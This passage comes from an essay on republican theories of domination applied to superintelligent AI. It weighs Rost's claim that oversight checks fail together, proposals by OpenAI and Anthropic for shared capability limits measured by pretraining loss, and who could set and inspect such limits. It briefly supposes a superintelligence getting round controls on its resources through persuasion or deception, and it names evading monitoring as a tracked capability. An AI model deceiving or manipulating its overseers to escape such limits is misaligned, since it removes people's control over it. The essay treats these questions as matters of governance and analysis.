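Rost concludes that institutional reform cannot end this sort of domination. When a central bank or a ministry has too much power, republicans recommend changing its mandate, strengthening its overseers or replacing its officials. If the power comes from the gap in ability itself, he writes, "this prescription loses its target". His example assumes favourable conditions, in which the system tries to do its job, has a limited constitutional role such as checking compliance with a treaty, and needs periodic reauthorisation, and human institutions may override it.

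His most original point is that the checks fail together. A central bank publishes its minutes, its officials testify to parliament, and politicians appoint its leaders. If each check misses an abuse one time in ten, and the misses are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But suppose all three work only if the overseers understand what the bank is doing, and the overseers fail to understand it one time in ten. Then all three miss the abuse one time in ten, and three checks are no better than one.

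The limits on a system's role would also weaken over time. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it did them well, and emergencies would bring further powers that nobody took back. Rost compares the system to a Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in a crisis for no more than six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but many other Romans expected him to.

Rost's argument depends on the word "capability", which covers both what a system can work out and what it can do. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years but dominate nobody, because they control only the pieces. Reformers can still decide which accounts, machines and money an AI system may use, and who can cut its power supply, without following its reasoning. A superintelligence might get round these limits by persuasion or deception. Reformers therefore have something to act on for as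 long as the limits hold, and Rost's conclusion applies only after they fail.

Rost also says that rulers and the ruled have always been roughly comparable in intellect. That is true of individuals, but no single citizen understands everything a large bank does. Regulators can oversee the bank partly because it consists of people, some of whom will testify, leak documents or refuse an order. If AI systems did most of the bank's work, regulators would lose those witnesses long before anyone built a superintelligence. This danger is nearer than the one he discusses, and rules can still deal with it, for example by requiring that certain decisions pass through human staff whom the law protects when they object.

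Critics may say Rost rigged the result by testing a superhuman ruler against standards designed for human ones. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failures show which assumptions democratic theory had never needed to state. The reply is fair, but it means he has shown only that a superintelligent ruler is incompatible with public reasoning and popular control, not that it would govern badly.

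### A limit on how capable AI may become

If institutions cannot restrain a superintelligence once it exists, the remaining remedy is to prevent AI from becoming that capable, much as Eucken wanted the state to prevent economic power from forming. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November, writing that they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their future.

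The two executives propose that AI should not exceed people's abilities by more than an agreed margin, which can grow as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also propose that a company that wants to pass a threshold should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason: even a perfectly aligned AI, if it is vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control". This is close to Sparrow's argument, though the executives may be more worried about accidents than about freedom. Their text does also mention "individual agency".

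For a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the word that actually comes next a one-in-eight chance on average has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Pretraining loss is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains them:

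- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.
- A company can move the number by changing how it trains or tests the model.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem with reinforcement learning.

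| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet similarly rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in loss. oaoage adds that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company takes its own measurements. Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

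These objections concern the choice of measure, not having a limit. Any single number would have some of the same faults, as Khan's 40 per cent market share did. A limit can be useful without measuring power perfectly, provided that someone can revise it when companies find a way round it.

### Who would set the limit

According to Constantin, OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. It says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would constrain a company if someone else judged its safeguards. But a company that adopts its own limit and judges its own safeguards can drop the limit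 whenever it likes, so its power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense, however cautious it is.

The companies could instead bind one another, but an agreement among competitors not to improve a product beyond a certain point looks like a cartel. The Saxon pulp makers also defended their cartel as a way to end ruinous competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from professional engineers, who argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The leading companies might also set a limit that is well above their current models and expensive for newcomers to comply with. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, yet the company also wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The Staffordshire potters asked Parliament for a law in 1863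 for the same reason.

A government can make the limit binding, though it would then hold the power that the limit is meant to control. It could exempt its own army. Pettit lists two kinds of state power that apply here, the power to treat similar cases differently and the power to choose whatever uniform laws it likes. The rule of law restrains the first, while elections and the right to contest decisions restrain the second. His test of whether they restrain it well enough is whether people who lose have good reason to think that they had tough luck and were not the victims of a hostile will. A company might have good reason to think so if an independent office set the limit after a public hearing, but not if its competitors had fixed the limit just below its next model. People in other countries, who would live with the consequences but have no vote, would not have good reason to think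 so either. Altman's call to the UN Security Council in September for countries to adopt shared standards partly recognises their position, but each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions.

Whoever sets the limit needs information from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access like that of its own risk teams. One such organisation, METR, has already assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers.

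That is a plausible reason, and it will apply to any serious inspection, because the facts that show how close a company is to a limit are also those its competitors most want. Evaluators whom a company invites can see only what it chooses to show them and publish only what it approves. Tax inspectors also handle commercial secrets, but the law entitles them to see the accounts and punishes them for leaking, and the taxpayer cannot dismiss them.
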